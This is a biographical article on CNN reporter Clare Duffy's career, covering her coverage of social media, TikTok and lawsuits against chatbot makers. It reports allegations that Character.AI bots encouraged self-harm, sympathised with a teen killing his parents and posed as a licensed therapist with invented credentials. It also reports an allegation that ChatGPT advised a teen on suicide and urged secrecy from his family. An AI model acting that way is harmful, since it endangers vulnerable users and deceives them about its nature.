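# Clare Duffy: career as a CNN technology reporter

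## What did Clare Duffy study, and where did Duffy report before CNN?

Clare Duffy is a technology reporter for CNN Business in New York and the host of the CNN podcast "Terms of Service with Clare Duffy", which launched in November 2024. She covers social media, artificial intelligence and the strategies of the largest technology companies. Roush (2025), in *Duffy in tech reporting "that impacts consumers"*, excerpted an interview in which Duffy defined her beat as "tech that impacts consumers". It has come to include chatbots, some of which people use as a friend, a partner or a fictional character, as on Character.AI. Much of the evidence for a career like this comes from bylines, which link a reporter to a subject on a particular date.

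### The University of Portland and The Beacon

Duffy grew up in San Luis Obispo, California, where she worked on her high school newspaper. She took communication studies at the University of Portland, in Oregon, which had no journalism major. She spent her sophomore year in Salzburg, Austria, and graduated in 2017. She got her practical training at The Beacon, the university's student newspaper, where she started as a news reporter, became news editor, and was managing editor by April 2017, when Mia Davis profiled her.

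Duffy's author page at The Beacon, *Clare Duffy*, lists a lot of hard news from that last spring. She covered a student-government election that went to a runoff, and a student's $4.75 million lawsuit against Broadway Cab over a sexual assault by one of the company's drivers. After the March 2017 attack in London, she reported that the university had accounted for all of its students there. In another piece, Muslim women on campus explained in their own words what the hijab meant to them. The page also includes a podcast about the cider on tap that week at the campus pub, which Duffy made with a colleague, Cheyenne Schoen, about seven years before CNN gave her a podcast of her own.

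It is unclear whether Duffy won any student awards. In April 2016 The Beacon won four regional prizes from the Society of Professional Journalists in a contest for student media in Oregon, Washington, Idaho, Montana and Alaska. The university's staff newsletter, UPbeat, reported the prizes in *Beacon Amasses Awards, Internships, Says Goodbye to Print* (2016) and tagged the item with the names of Duffy and several colleagues. The tag is weak evidence that Duffy won a prize, because the item also covered internships and Duffy had one that summer.

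Duffy gives the most credit to Nancy Copic, a former television news anchor in Portland who advised the student paper, The Beacon, for almost 16 years. When Copic retired, the paper quoted an email from Duffy about her in *Nancy Copic, longtime Beacon adviser, heads into 'inspirement'*. Duffy wrote that when a university official insisted that students leave their recording devices behind for complicated interviews, Copic trained them to keep rewording the same question until they were confident that they had the correct answer in their notes. Each rewording gave the official another chance to confirm or contradict an answer that students couldn't check against a recording later.

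Duffy also told the paper that she often jokes she "majored in The Beacon". The joke seems to have been common in the newsroom. Malika Andrews, a Beacon colleague from the same class who later covered basketball for ESPN, made it in almost the same words to Ghorbani-Elizeh (2020), who was writing for the university's alumni magazine.

Duffy had two internships outside the university before she graduated. She spent the summer of 2016 at The Bulletin, the newspaper in Bend, Oregon. In the spring of 2017 she was a production intern on "Think Out Loud", Oregon Public Broadcasting's talk show.

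Duffy told Davis at the time that she hoped to become a foreign correspondent, for an employer such as the New York Times or the CBS programme "60 Minutes", because the job would combine writing with travel. She did not mention technology or business among her goals, and she admitted that she had no solid long-term plan. She had an internship at the Portland Business Journal, and it made her a business reporter.

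### The Portland Business Journal

The Portland Business Journal is a weekly newspaper owned by the chain American City Business Journals. Sportswear is an important subject for the paper because Nike has its headquarters just outside Portland, and Columbia Sportswear and the North American arm of Adidas are also in the area. The paper still treats these companies as a beat of their own. *Portland Biz Journal seeks a retail and sports business reporter* (Roush, 2026) reposted a job notice that lists all three among the industry giants the new reporter would cover.

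Matthew Kish, who had been at the paper since 2006, covered that beat in 2017. Talking Biz News' *ACBJ's best beat reporter talks about covering Nike* reports that his employer honoured him as the best beat reporter in its chain and that he also taught journalism at the University of Portland, though no source says he taught Duffy. He spent the 2017–18 academic year at Columbia University in New York on a Knight-Bagehot fellowship, which lets working journalists study economics and business, so the paper needed someone to fill in.

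The Portland Business Journal chose Duffy, who had only just arrived, to cover sportswear while Kish was away. On July 30, 2017, Roush (2017) reprinted Kish's note to readers in *Duffy to cover sportswear at Portland Biz Journal during Kish absence*. Kish wrote that Duffy would produce most of the paper's coverage of Nike, Adidas, Columbia Sportswear, Under Armour and others. By then, about three months after Davis's profile, she had moved from intern to reporter.

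In his note, Kish named only sportswear as Duffy's beat. He promised readers that the paper would continue to cover banking but didn't say who would write about it. The evidence that Duffy also covered banking comes from CNN's later biographies of her, which list footwear, apparel and banking as her subjects in Portland, and from a prize-winning story about lending.

Four of her stories from 2017 are identifiable, and Kish mentioned two of them in his note. One was about that year's designers in Doernbecher Freestyle, a Nike programme in which young patients at a Portland children's hospital design shoes. The other was a profile of Mike Friton, a former Nike designer. A newcomer could report both features without years of contacts inside the company.

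The other two did well in a professional contest. SPJ Oregon's *2017 Northwest Excellence in Journalism Contest Winners* lists "Small business lending craters, communities suffer", by Kish and Duffy, first for business reporting. "Nike: Stuck inside the box", which Duffy wrote alone, was runner-up for sports reporting, behind a story by Kerry Eggers of the Portland Tribune. Both results were strong for someone who had been a student until that spring, but she was not competing with The Oregonian or The Seattle Times, because the division was for newsrooms with the equivalent of 8 to 16 full-time staff.

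When CNN (2024) announced the podcast, it cited the lending story, which it described as being about inequities in small business lending. It credited Duffy with first place and didn't mention Kish, though his name comes first on the contest list. It is fairer to say that Duffy shared the prize with Kish, the paper's most experienced reporter on the subject. The Nike story is better evidence of what Duffy could do alone.

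The Portland job seems to have been useful preparation for her current one. Nike and Adidas, like Apple and Meta, are large companies whose products people use every day, so a reporter has to cover both the businesses and their part in customers' lives. Duffy does not make that comparison in any of these accounts, and she may have moved from covering shoes to covering technology as much because of which jobs were open.

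### Columbia and the move to CNN

Duffy's second degree is from Columbia University's Graduate School of Journalism. CNN (2025) lists the degree in the biography it issued when it promoted her from writer to reporter, but does not give the programme or year. CNN also does not say when she joined the network.

Other dates help narrow down when Duffy graduated from Columbia and joined CNN. She was in the Portland newsroom by July 2017, assigned to cover for Kish until he came back. He did return, as Talking Biz News' *Business Insider hires Portland Biz Journal's Kish to cover sportswear* reported that he was still writing about sportswear for the paper when Business Insider hired him, after 15 years there. If Duffy stayed for his whole year away, she could not have started at Columbia before the summer of 2018. A full-time master's degree there takes about one academic year, so she would have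 graduated in the spring of 2019 and joined CNN around then at the earliest. These dates are an inference, since she could have left Portland early or studied part-time while working.

The latest possible date is firmer. In March 2020, six Beacon students and Copic travelled to New York for a student journalism conference. Ghorbani-Elizeh reported that they met three alumnae who lived there, including "CNN's Clare Duffy '17". The article came out that June, so strictly it shows only that Duffy was at CNN by then, but the students had gone to hear the three women talk about their newsrooms, which suggests Duffy was already there in March. Duffy therefore joined CNN after July 2017 and almost certainly by March 2020, most likely in the last nine or ten months of that period.

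Other journalists have the same or a similar name, such as Claire or Kate Duffy, so the link between the Portland student and the CNN reporter needs evidence. Both The Beacon and CNN provide it. The Beacon published a photograph of Copic with Duffy, its former managing editor, at CNN in New York. The caption gives Duffy's class year and her job covering technology for CNN Business. CNN's biography of its reporter lists the University of Portland, the Portland Business Journal and San Luis Obispo.

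## What did Duffy cover in the first years at CNN Business?

By October 2021 Duffy was covering social-media companies. Her earlier coverage is less certain. CNN says she took on her current subjects while she was a writer for CNN Business, but it does not say when. She may have spent 2019 and 2020 on general business news, as a new arrival from a regional business weekly might, or started with technology.

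### The Facebook Papers

In autumn 2021 Facebook faced a scandal over its own research after Frances Haugen, a former employee, leaked internal documents. Her lawyers disclosed them to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and gave Congress redacted copies. A consortium of 17 American news organisations, including CNN, obtained the redacted versions. On October 25 CNN's live page, *Internal Facebook documents revealed*, gathered its stories based on more than ten thousand pages of material.

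In *Facebook has known it has a human trafficking problem for years*, Duffy used the company's reports to reconstruct what its staff knew and when. The article covered "domestic servitude", Facebook's term for trafficking people into work in private homes through force or deception. In March 2018 employees flagged Instagram profiles that offered domestic workers for sale. According to an internal report from the following year, the company took no action because the profiles did not count as a violation under its policies. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesperson, told CNN that the company did have a policy against exploitation at the time and later strengthened it. In autumn 2019 the BBC told Facebook about an investigation it was preparing into the trade, and Facebook removed 703 profiles. Apple then threatened to drop Facebook and Instagram from its App Store. Within about a week, Facebook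 acted against more than 130,000 pieces of related content in Arabic.

The Wall Street Journal had reported Apple's threat a month earlier, but Duffy's story added evidence that the problem continued after the emergency. In February 2021 Facebook's researchers wrote that the company still lacked robust ways to detect the recruitment of domestic workers in English and Tagalog, even though the Philippines was one of the main countries the victims came from. CNN also searched Instagram the week before publication, using search terms and account-naming patterns from Facebook's research, and found several accounts that appeared to offer workers for sale. One listed women's ages, heights and weights. Facebook confirmed that the posts broke its rules and removed them after CNN asked.

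Facebook's head of communications, John Pinette, had argued that nobody could draw fair conclusions about the company from "a curated selection" of its millions of documents. That is a reasonable objection to a story that relies only on leaked papers, since Haugen chose what to copy, but it has much less force against the accounts CNN found, which anyone could find on Instagram that week. The German broadcaster DW included CNN's search in its coverage, alongside Facebook's admission that it had known about the problem before the BBC got in touch.

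Earlier that month, O'Sullivan, Duffy and Jorgensen had also reported, in *Instagram promoted pages glorifying eating disorders to teen accounts*, that Instagram's algorithms had recommended accounts with names such as "Eternally starved" to an account registered to a 13-year-old girl. According to Dawson (2021), in *Instagram admits that it promoted pro eating disorder content to teens*, the staff of Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator from Connecticut, had created the account and used it to follow several dieting and pro-eating-disorder pages. More extreme recommendations followed almost at once. Instagram told CNN that the recommended accounts broke its rules.

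The account shows that the recommendation system could push a child who was already interested in dieting towards something worse. But it was a single account, set up by a politician who was investigating the company, so it can't show how often this happened to real teenagers. Facebook's own research pointed the same way. CNN noted an internal finding, first published by the Journal, that 17% of teenage girls on Instagram felt the app made eating problems such as anorexia worse.

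### Twitter's sale and its whistleblower

Twitter agreed to sell itself to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, on April 25, 2022 (McCluskey, 2022, *Elon Musk Buys Twitter in $44 Billion Deal*). CNN's main story, *Elon Musk to buy Twitter in $44 billion deal*, carried Duffy's name alone, with a note that two colleagues had contributed. She began with the details a shareholder would want. Musk would pay $54.20 a share, 38% above the price on the day before he revealed his stake. He had lined up $46.5 billion in financing, which seemed to have forced the board to take him seriously, and an analyst suggested that falling prices for social-media shares had made a rival bidder hard to find.

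In the second half of the story, written for Twitter users, Duffy reported that some industry experts worried Musk's promise to protect free speech could mean undoing the company's work against harassment and misinformation. She also asked whether Musk would let Donald Trump back on the platform before the 2024 election. In an internal message obtained by CNN, Twitter's chief executive, Parag Agrawal, told employees that they were probably still working out what the deal meant for them.

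The story ended with an email address for "CNN Business tech reporter Clare Duffy". This shows that technology was her beat by April 2022, though her formal title was still writer.

Four months later, Duffy worked on a second big leak. On August 23, 2022, O'Sullivan, Duffy and Fung reported on a disclosure that only CNN and The Washington Post had obtained (*Ex-Twitter exec blows the whistle, alleging reckless and negligent cybersecurity policies*, 2022). Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former head of security, had sent it to Congress and federal agencies the month before. He alleged that Twitter's security was so poor that it endangered users' personal information, shareholders and national security. He also alleged that the company gave wide access to user data without oversight and did not delete it consistently, according to IAPP's *Whistleblower disclosures allege Twitter cybersecurity issues*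 (2022). Twitter replied that privacy and security had long been priorities across the company.

Three reporters shared the byline, which doesn't show what each did, so it would be wrong to credit Duffy with the scoop. But she was on a team that CNN trusted with a sensitive document less than a year after the Facebook series. Haugen and Zatko had both taken inside knowledge of a social-media company to regulators and Congress, and in both cases the reporters had to explain a technical dispute to readers who knew the company mainly as an app on their phones.

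### TikTok, and the first stories about generative AI

More of Duffy's stories are available for 2024. Style Magazine's *Clare Duffy, CNN* lists pieces that the magazine republished, with a headline and an opening line or two for each. The list has no dates, but the events in the stories show roughly when they were written. The headlines aren't always reliable, since one about a Daniel Day-Lewis film appears above a story about YouTube guessing its users' ages. The list also includes only some of Duffy's work and doesn't name any co-authors.

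Twelve of the stories date from about January to April 2024, and all are about technology. Nine concern social-media companies or Musk, who by then owned Twitter and had renamed it X. Several are business news. Meta, Facebook's renamed parent company, announced its first dividend after its quarterly profits tripled, and Reddit filed to go public after nearly 20 years without a profit. Others cover X under Musk, including the appointment of a head of safety more than a year after the previous one left.

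That March, just after the House of Representatives passed a bill that could ban TikTok in the United States, Duffy wrote an explainer that she opened by telling worried users not to panic yet. The following January, three days before the ban was due, she wrote about the apps that users were moving to. In the summer of 2025 she explained why a sale might require Americans to download a new version of TikTok. All three stories start from the practical question of what will happen to the app on the reader's phone.

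The other three stories from early 2024 are about generative AI, software that produces text, images or sound. In February, Meta said it would label AI-generated images made with other companies' tools, and Duffy discussed the announcement in light of the coming election and the danger of misinformation. She next covered an OpenAI tool that could imitate human voices, describing how it might help people with disabilities and how others might abuse it. The third and lightest story was about a model built by Microsoft researchers that could animate a photograph of a face to match a recording. Its headline described the Mona Lisa rapping.

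In the three early AI stories, Duffy treated the technology as a product with risks, usually deception. None covered the competition between AI companies, which became a large part of her work in 2025. They are unlikely to be her first stories on AI, since OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, more than a year before the earliest of them, and a CNN technology reporter would have had many reasons to mention it in between.

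### Explaining the platforms on WNYC

In April 2025 Duffy took questions about all of these companies in a segment of "All Of It", a programme on the New York public station WNYC. The host, Alison Stewart, also took calls from listeners. WNYC's transcript, *X, TikTok, and the AI Revolution Explained*, is a good record of how Duffy explains things without a prepared text.

Stewart began with the antitrust trial in which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused Meta of building an illegal monopoly. Duffy explained the government's argument that Meta bought Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 and WhatsApp for $19 billion in 2014 to avoid competing with them. She then gave Meta's response that it has plenty of competition from TikTok, YouTube and Snapchat. When Stewart asked why the FTC was acting so late, Duffy said that Meta was asking much the same thing, and that the agency was concerned about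 the harm to consumers' choices and perhaps to the prices advertisers pay.

She also explained well why market definition mattered, though she didn't use the term. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had testified that people were adding fewer friends on Facebook and now went to public feeds for entertainment, often from strangers, which they discussed with friends in private messages. If that is how people use social media, YouTube and TikTok are direct rivals and Meta looks much less like a monopolist. The judge rejected the FTC's case in November 2025. Prowly's media database lists Duffy's report on the ruling, which spared Meta from having to spin off two of its most popular platforms.

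To answer the TikTok question, Duffy explained the law Congress had passed requiring the app's Chinese owner, ByteDance, to sell it or face a ban. President Trump had twice postponed enforcement, but she said the law allowed only one 90-day extension, and only if there had been significant progress towards a sale, which she doubted. The companies that kept TikTok running were therefore "technically" breaking the law and relying on Trump's word that the Justice Department would not take action against them. She said a deal had been close, with American investors taking control and ByteDance keeping a minority stake, but then Trump raised tariffs on China, and ByteDance said Beijing would not approve it. She also told listeners that creators would find TikTok hard to replace because it shows people videos it predicts they will like, whoever made them, so a newcomer can find an audience quickly.

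Musk had just sold X to xAI, his own AI company. Duffy admitted that it seemed "kind of silly" for a man to sell a company to himself, but offered two possible reasons. The first, which she presented as a guess about Musk's thinking, was that AI was probably a more sustainable business than X had ever been. The second was that the companies were already connected, since xAI trained its language model on people's posts and pictures on X, and its chatbot, Grok, answered questions inside X's threads. The second reason is stronger because it describes something listeners could see for themselves.

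Elsewhere in the interview, Duffy was more opinionated than she tends to be in her news stories. She told a caller who had switched to a flip phone that regulators had failed to restrain technology companies, whose profits depend on keeping people scrolling. She also criticised Zuckerberg, who had ended Meta's American fact-checking programme, complaining of political bias and censorship. Duffy pointed out that the fact-checkers only labelled posts, while Meta alone decided what to remove, and said she thought Zuckerberg was trying to shift the responsibility onto them. The fact that Meta alone decided on removals answers much of his complaint, but her account of his motive is an inference.

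### Teenagers, documents and the courts

Duffy continued to report on the harm that social media may do to teenagers, which she had covered in her 2021 Instagram story. In January 2024 she reported on a hearing where members of Congress questioned technology executives about the risks to young users. A few weeks later she profiled Raúl Torrez, a former prosecutor of child abusers who was suing Meta on behalf of New Mexico for allegedly enabling them. That autumn she covered Instagram's decision to move millions of teenagers into more private accounts, and then lawsuits by 14 state attorneys general who alleged that TikTok had "addicted" children.

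Two of Duffy's 2025 stories relied on material from inside social-media companies. The first, listed by Style Magazine, covered a newly unsealed video from North Carolina's lawsuit against TikTok. In the video, current and former employees raised concerns about how the app's algorithm could affect young users' mental health. The second, which Prowly lists among her late-2025 articles, covered a suit whose plaintiffs alleged that social-media companies had buried their own research on harm to teenagers. The article's opening lines named Meta, YouTube, TikTok and Snapchat. On her podcast, Duffy discussed a 2026 verdict against Meta and YouTube in a Los Angeles case.

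In 2021 the inside information had come from a whistleblower, but by 2025 much of it was coming from the courts, where plaintiffs can force a company to hand over its records and a judge can later unseal them. This helps reporters because the documents come with a case number and the company has to answer them. But lawyers choose damaging passages to quote, so Pinette's complaint about selective evidence applies to a lawsuit at least as well as it did to Haugen's files. The employees' video is evidence that people at TikTok were worried, but it can't establish how much harm the app did.

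The lawsuits also shifted the stories toward product design. American law largely protects platforms from liability for what their users post, so plaintiffs have tended to challenge design features, such as an algorithm that keeps a child watching. Duffy also covered age checks, another design question, at YouTube and the gaming platform Roblox. By the time families began to sue chatbot makers, she had already covered similar disputes involving young users, products designed to hold their attention, and what the companies knew.

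## How did AI companies and chatbot safety become a main part of Duffy's work?

In August 2024 OpenAI was worried that people might come to rely on ChatGPT for companionship because the company had given it a voice that sounded human. Duffy covered this concern in a story listed by Style Magazine. Two months later a mother in Florida alleged in court that chatbots made by another company, Character.AI, were responsible for her son's death.

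### Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI

Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, where users can create their own characters or choose existing ones, many of which imitate celebrities or fictional people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court that October. *Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against Character.AI Over Teen's Suicide* (Miller and Lennett, 2024) credited The New York Times with the first report.

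Duffy then interviewed Garcia and her lawyer for *‘There are no guardrails.’ This mom believes an AI chatbot is responsible*. The story probably came out on October 30, because Fortune quoted the same interview and reported that Garcia spoke to CNN on the Wednesday of the week after she sued.

Duffy took the history of the case from Garcia's complaint, the filing that opened the lawsuit, which contains allegations rather than findings. Garcia alleged that Setzer began using Character.AI in April 2023, and that within months he was spending more and more time alone in his bedroom and had quit the school's junior varsity basketball team. Her lawyers included in the complaint screenshots of his conversations with the bot. In one, the bot asks him whether he has been considering suicide. In a later one, it dismisses a reason he has given for holding back and tells him he can't do it.

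Garcia told Duffy in the interview that she had thought the chatbots were something like a video game, and had no idea that her son's conversations were so extensive or that many were sexually explicit. She said the bot was "prompting" the conversation about self-harm and "kind of directing it", though in the messages the bot also objected. Her other criticism was that no pop-up had directed her son to a crisis line.

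Character.AI did not contradict her in its reply. A spokesperson said the company was "heartbroken" but would not discuss the lawsuit. The spokesperson listed safety measures from the previous six months, a period that began in late April, about two months after Setzer died. They included a pop-up that refers users to a suicide-prevention line when they mention self-harm. Duffy pointed out that many of the changes came after his death.

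The company announced more changes on the day Garcia sued. It promised better detection of conversations that broke its guidelines, a revised reminder that the bot was not a person, and a notice after an hour on the platform. It also adjusted its model for users under 18 to make sensitive or suggestive content less likely. Garcia called the changes "too little, too late". She wanted the company to warn children and parents that the product was unsuitable for minors. Duffy found that Character.AI's website set the minimum age at 13, while Apple's App Store listed the app as 17+.

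Garcia's lawyer, Matthew Bergman, had founded the Social Media Victims Law Center, which was already suing Meta, Snapchat, TikTok and Discord on behalf of other families. He described AI to Duffy as "social media on steroids", but he also pointed out that Character.AI's own software, not other users, wrote the messages Setzer received. The company therefore probably had a weaker claim to the legal protection social networks have for their users' posts.

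The central claims were that Character.AI knowingly left out proper safeguards and that its chatbots were responsible for the death. Duffy attributed both to Garcia or her complaint. She went a little further in one sentence, where she wrote that the lawsuit showed parents might have reason to worry about AI. A lawsuit can't show that by itself, although the screenshots are some evidence for it.

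### The Texas families

Two families in Texas sued Character.AI that December. The Washington Post reported the suit first, according to The Barbed Wire's *AI Chatbot Suggested Texas Boy Kill His Parents, Terrifying Lawsuit Claims*. Duffy's report, *An autistic teen's parents say Character.AI said it was OK to kill*, appeared on December 10, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

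One case concerned a 17-year-old autistic boy, J.F., whose parents said that he stopped talking almost entirely, lost twenty pounds and attacked them when they tried to limit his screen time. They produced a message about those limits in which a bot mentioned news stories about children who kill their parents after years of abuse, and said that such stories made it "understand a little bit why it happens". CNN's headline was stronger than the message, in which the bot expressed sympathy for such killings but didn't tell the boy that it was acceptable to commit one. Duffy wrote more carefully that the bot had allegedly "implied" this. The other child was an 11-year-old girl who had downloaded the app at nine and, according to the complaint, repeatedly encountered sexualised conversations.

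The families asked for much more than Garcia had. They wanted the court to take the platform offline until Character.AI could prove it had fixed the dangers.

CNN also tested the product, as it had done with Instagram in 2021. J.F.'s parents alleged that he had talked to a bot posing as a psychologist, and CNN found "psychologist" and "therapist" bots on the platform. One claimed to be a licensed therapist who had worked since 1999. When CNN asked about its credentials, the bot invented an education and several specialties, under a disclaimer saying it was not a real person or licensed professional. The test makes that part of the parents' account more believable, but it doesn't show whether the bots caused the boy's breakdown.

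Both lawsuits also named Google, which employed Character.AI's two founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas. A Google spokesperson told Duffy that the companies were "completely separate, unrelated" and that Google had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's technology. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides linked*, reported that both men had worked at Google on the technology behind chatbots before they founded Character.AI, and that Google later rehired them. That history makes "unrelated" an exaggeration, but it doesn't prove that Google helped design the app.

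### The Raine family's suit against OpenAI

On August 26, 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. It was the first suit of its kind against the company, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI's ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, whereas Garcia thought other parents might never have heard of Character.AI.

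In *Parents of 16-year-old sue OpenAI, claiming ChatGPT advised on teen's suicide* (2025), Duffy reported that Raine had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and within months was telling it about his anxiety. His parents alleged that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts, advised him on methods and urged him to hide his intentions from his family.

The parents argued that ChatGPT was "functioning exactly as designed", because OpenAI had built it to validate whatever a user expressed. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNN that safeguards such as referrals to crisis lines work best in short exchanges and can become less reliable in long ones, where parts of the model's safety training "may degrade". If the parents are right, OpenAI would have to make the chatbot less agreeable. The problem the spokesperson described would need a narrower repair, but it is still serious because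 people use ChatGPT for hours at a time. The parents asked for age checks, parental controls, an automatic end to conversations about self-harm, and quarterly audits by an independent monitor.

Duffy added that OpenAI had just replaced GPT-4o, the model Raine used, with GPT-5. Some customers missed the older model's warmth, so the company let paying subscribers go back to GPT-4o. This complicates the question of blame, because customers had asked OpenAI to restore the agreeable manner that the Raines blamed for their son's death. Duffy also cited Altman's remark to The Verge that OpenAI believed fewer than 1% of users had unhealthy relationships with ChatGPT. ChatGPT had 700 million users, so 1% would be seven million people.

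OpenAI answered the suit in court that November. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said that ChatGPT had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he'd had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it. A chatbot can produce both referrals and harmful replies in the same long conversation, so the referrals, if they happened, don't rule out the harmful replies his parents allege.

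### What became of the cases

Character.AI had argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as free speech. The judge in Garcia's case rejected that argument and let most of her claims proceed. Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al* records the denial of the motion to dismiss in May 2025. The judge did not rule on what caused Setzer's death.

That October, Character.AI announced that it would stop users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. Duffy's colleague Lisa Eadicicco wrote CNN's main story on the decision, *After a wave of lawsuits, Character.AI will no longer let teens chat*, with a contribution from Hadas Gold. Eadicicco reported that the company had acted after questions from regulators and recent news reports. Duffy's stories may have been among those reports, but the company did not name any. The restriction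 took effect on November 25, according to the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator. Teenagers could still make videos and stories with the characters.

Other CNN reporters also covered chatbots and suicide. Rob Kuznia, Allison Gordon and Ed Lavandera reported on another family who said that ChatGPT had encouraged their son to kill himself.

Duffy reported the end of the Garcia case in *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. A court filing of January 7, 2026, showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google. The defendants had also settled four cases in New York, Colorado and Texas. Duffy did not identify these cases, but they probably include the suit she covered in December 2024. The terms were not available.

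Duffy updated the story nearly a week later, when Character.AI and Bergman's firm issued a joint statement praising the company's "innovative and decisive steps" on AI safety for teenagers. Because the families' lawyers had called the same product "defective and deadly" in the Texas complaint, the statement is stronger evidence that the parties settled than that the product is safe.

The Florida court dismissed Garcia's case but gave the parties 90 days to complete the settlement or reopen the case for good cause, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reported. That period ended in April, and no source reports that anyone reopened the case. A jury will not hear Garcia's evidence that the chatbots contributed to her son's death.

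The Raine case is still open. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated it with 12 other cases against OpenAI so that one court could handle their shared evidence and legal questions (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026). By July there were about two dozen suits, and lawyers for the plaintiffs expected 50 or more. Swift (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* that the litigation could last for years. In August another San Francisco judge, Ethan P. Schulman, appointed the lawyers who will lead it for the plaintiffs (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026).

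### AI companies and jobs

Chatbot safety was only part of Duffy's work on AI. When an interviewer asked her in July 2025 for examples of her stories on social media, AI and large technology companies, all three examples in the part of the interview that Roush excerpted were about AI. She was writing about its effect on the job market, the competition between AI companies for talent and acquisitions, and how AI was changing people's relationships, including how they used it to improve their dating lives.

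Her stories from that summer fit the description. One, which was included in Style Magazine's list, was a guide to the people Meta was hiring at great expense. Zuckerberg wanted Meta to be the first company to reach superintelligence, which Duffy defined as AI better than all humans at all knowledge work. Another story covered Nvidia's unusual agreement to give the United States government a percentage of its sales of high-end AI chips in China. Most AI companies depend on Nvidia's chips.

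In November 2025 Duffy covered Nvidia's quarterly results, which beat Wall Street's expectations at a time when investors feared an AI bubble. Within days she wrote in another piece, also listed by Prowly, that Nvidia had tried to calm those fears with its strong earnings but might not have succeeded. She had done similar business reporting on Nike and Twitter, but Nvidia's results could move the whole stock market.

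There is less evidence of Duffy covering AI's effect on jobs. In July 2025 she reported that Microsoft was laying off around 9,000 people, its largest cuts since 2023, but she did not attribute them to AI in the story's opening. A better example is her report on police departments that use AI to help draft reports. She began with Scott Brittingham, an officer in Fort Collins, Colorado, who had taken pride in writing his own reports for nine years. She approached automation through one officer's task, much as she began her TikTok explainers with the app on a reader's phone.

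### Who makes the rules

Duffy's policy stories often covered the division of power between Washington and the states. In 2025 she reported on a bill from two Republican lawmakers that would make Apple and Google verify the ages of all app store users. Utah had already passed a similar law. That November she reported that President Trump had drafted an executive order to block states from enforcing their own AI regulations. She wrote that the plan alarmed technology safety advocates and state lawmakers from both parties.

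Another story around the same time described OpenAI and Microsoft joining state law enforcers in an AI safety effort. State officials had also brought several of the social-media cases Duffy covered, including New Mexico's suit against Meta and the 14 states' suits against TikTok. An order stopping states from enforcing AI rules would therefore have limited some of the officials most active on her beat.

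In autumn 2024, Duffy covered deepfake pornography, which uses AI to put a real person's likeness into sexual images, in a guide to protecting oneself from it. The lawyer Carrie Goldberg told her that anyone with a human form could become a victim. The Take It Down Act, a 2025 federal law, later banned publishing intimate images without consent, including ones made with AI, but no source lists a written story by Duffy about it.

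### The promotion, and what Duffy covers now

CNN promoted Duffy from writer to reporter on September 11, 2025, about two weeks after the Raine story. In its announcement, CNN highlighted her recent work on how AI was reshaping the workforce and on AI's toll on adolescent mental health, but did not say that this work had earned her the promotion. She had already been reporting for CNN for years as a writer.

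The two lists of her stories show roughly how far her work had moved toward AI. Of the 12 identifiable stories from early 2024, three were about AI. Prowly lists ten different stories from around November 2025, and seven were mainly about AI, including one on eBay's use of it and one on an AI pendant that had provoked a public backlash. Both lists are small and incomplete, so the proportions are approximate, but the change is too large to dismiss easily.

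It is harder to tell whether Duffy or her editors made the change, because an editor may have assigned the stories that carry her byline. Technology desks at other outlets were also giving more space to AI, and the Times and the Post reported on the two Character.AI suits before Duffy did. The July interview is the best evidence of her personal interest. She called the use of AI in dating "fascinating" and said that whether AI would bring people closer together or pull them apart was "a big question for me right now".

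The dated evidence for the second half of 2026 comes from Duffy's CNN podcast, *Terms of Service with Clare Duffy*. Episodes listed that August were about school phone bans and social media's effects on life offline. They show that she still covers technology in everyday life and that AI has not replaced her older subjects. No source shows how much of her written work in those months was about AI.

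## What does Duffy's podcast do, and what has Duffy said about AI?

Duffy pitched "Terms of Service" to CNN because she thought technology reporters focused too much on the future. She told the University of Portland's magazine that reporters "weren't always connecting the dots" between new technology and people's lives in the present (Murphy Moo, *Today's Tech with Clare Duffy*, 2025).

CNN released the first two episodes on November 12, 2024. In one, Carrie Goldberg, the lawyer from Duffy's guide to deepfake pornography, explained what victims can do. In the other, Duffy asked Leah Plunkett how much parents should post about their children. Plunkett is a lawyer who has written a book on the subject.

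### How the podcast works

Episodes come out most Tuesdays and last 18 to 42 minutes. Duffy usually interviews one or two people about a problem listeners might have, and the guests end with advice. In January 2025, for example, Gary Schildhorn described a phone call from someone who sounded like his son and said he was in jail after a car accident. Scammers had cloned the son's voice and nearly got $9,000 from Schildhorn. Hany Farid, an expert in digital forensics, then explained how the cloning works and how to guard against it.

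Many guests are executives at the companies whose products Duffy is discussing, including the chief executives of Roblox and the dating app Hinge, and a Google vice president who explained the newest features of the company's search engine. Executives know their products well but have a reason to praise them. Duffy dealt with this problem better on sports betting. In February 2026 she interviewed Harry Levant, a gambling counsellor who urged caution, and in April she asked the president of FanDuel, the largest betting app in the United States, about safety. The notes to the April episode referred listeners to the February one.

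CNN makes the podcast with Goat Rodeo, an audio production company. Rebecca Seidel is the lead producer there, and Megan Nadolski and Ian Enright are the executive producers. Matt Martinez was CNN's senior producer for the podcast until spring 2026, when Dan Bloom took over. Goat Rodeo first appears in the episode notes in August 2025, but earlier notes had no production credits, so it may have been involved from the start. No source gives the audience size.

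### What the episodes are about

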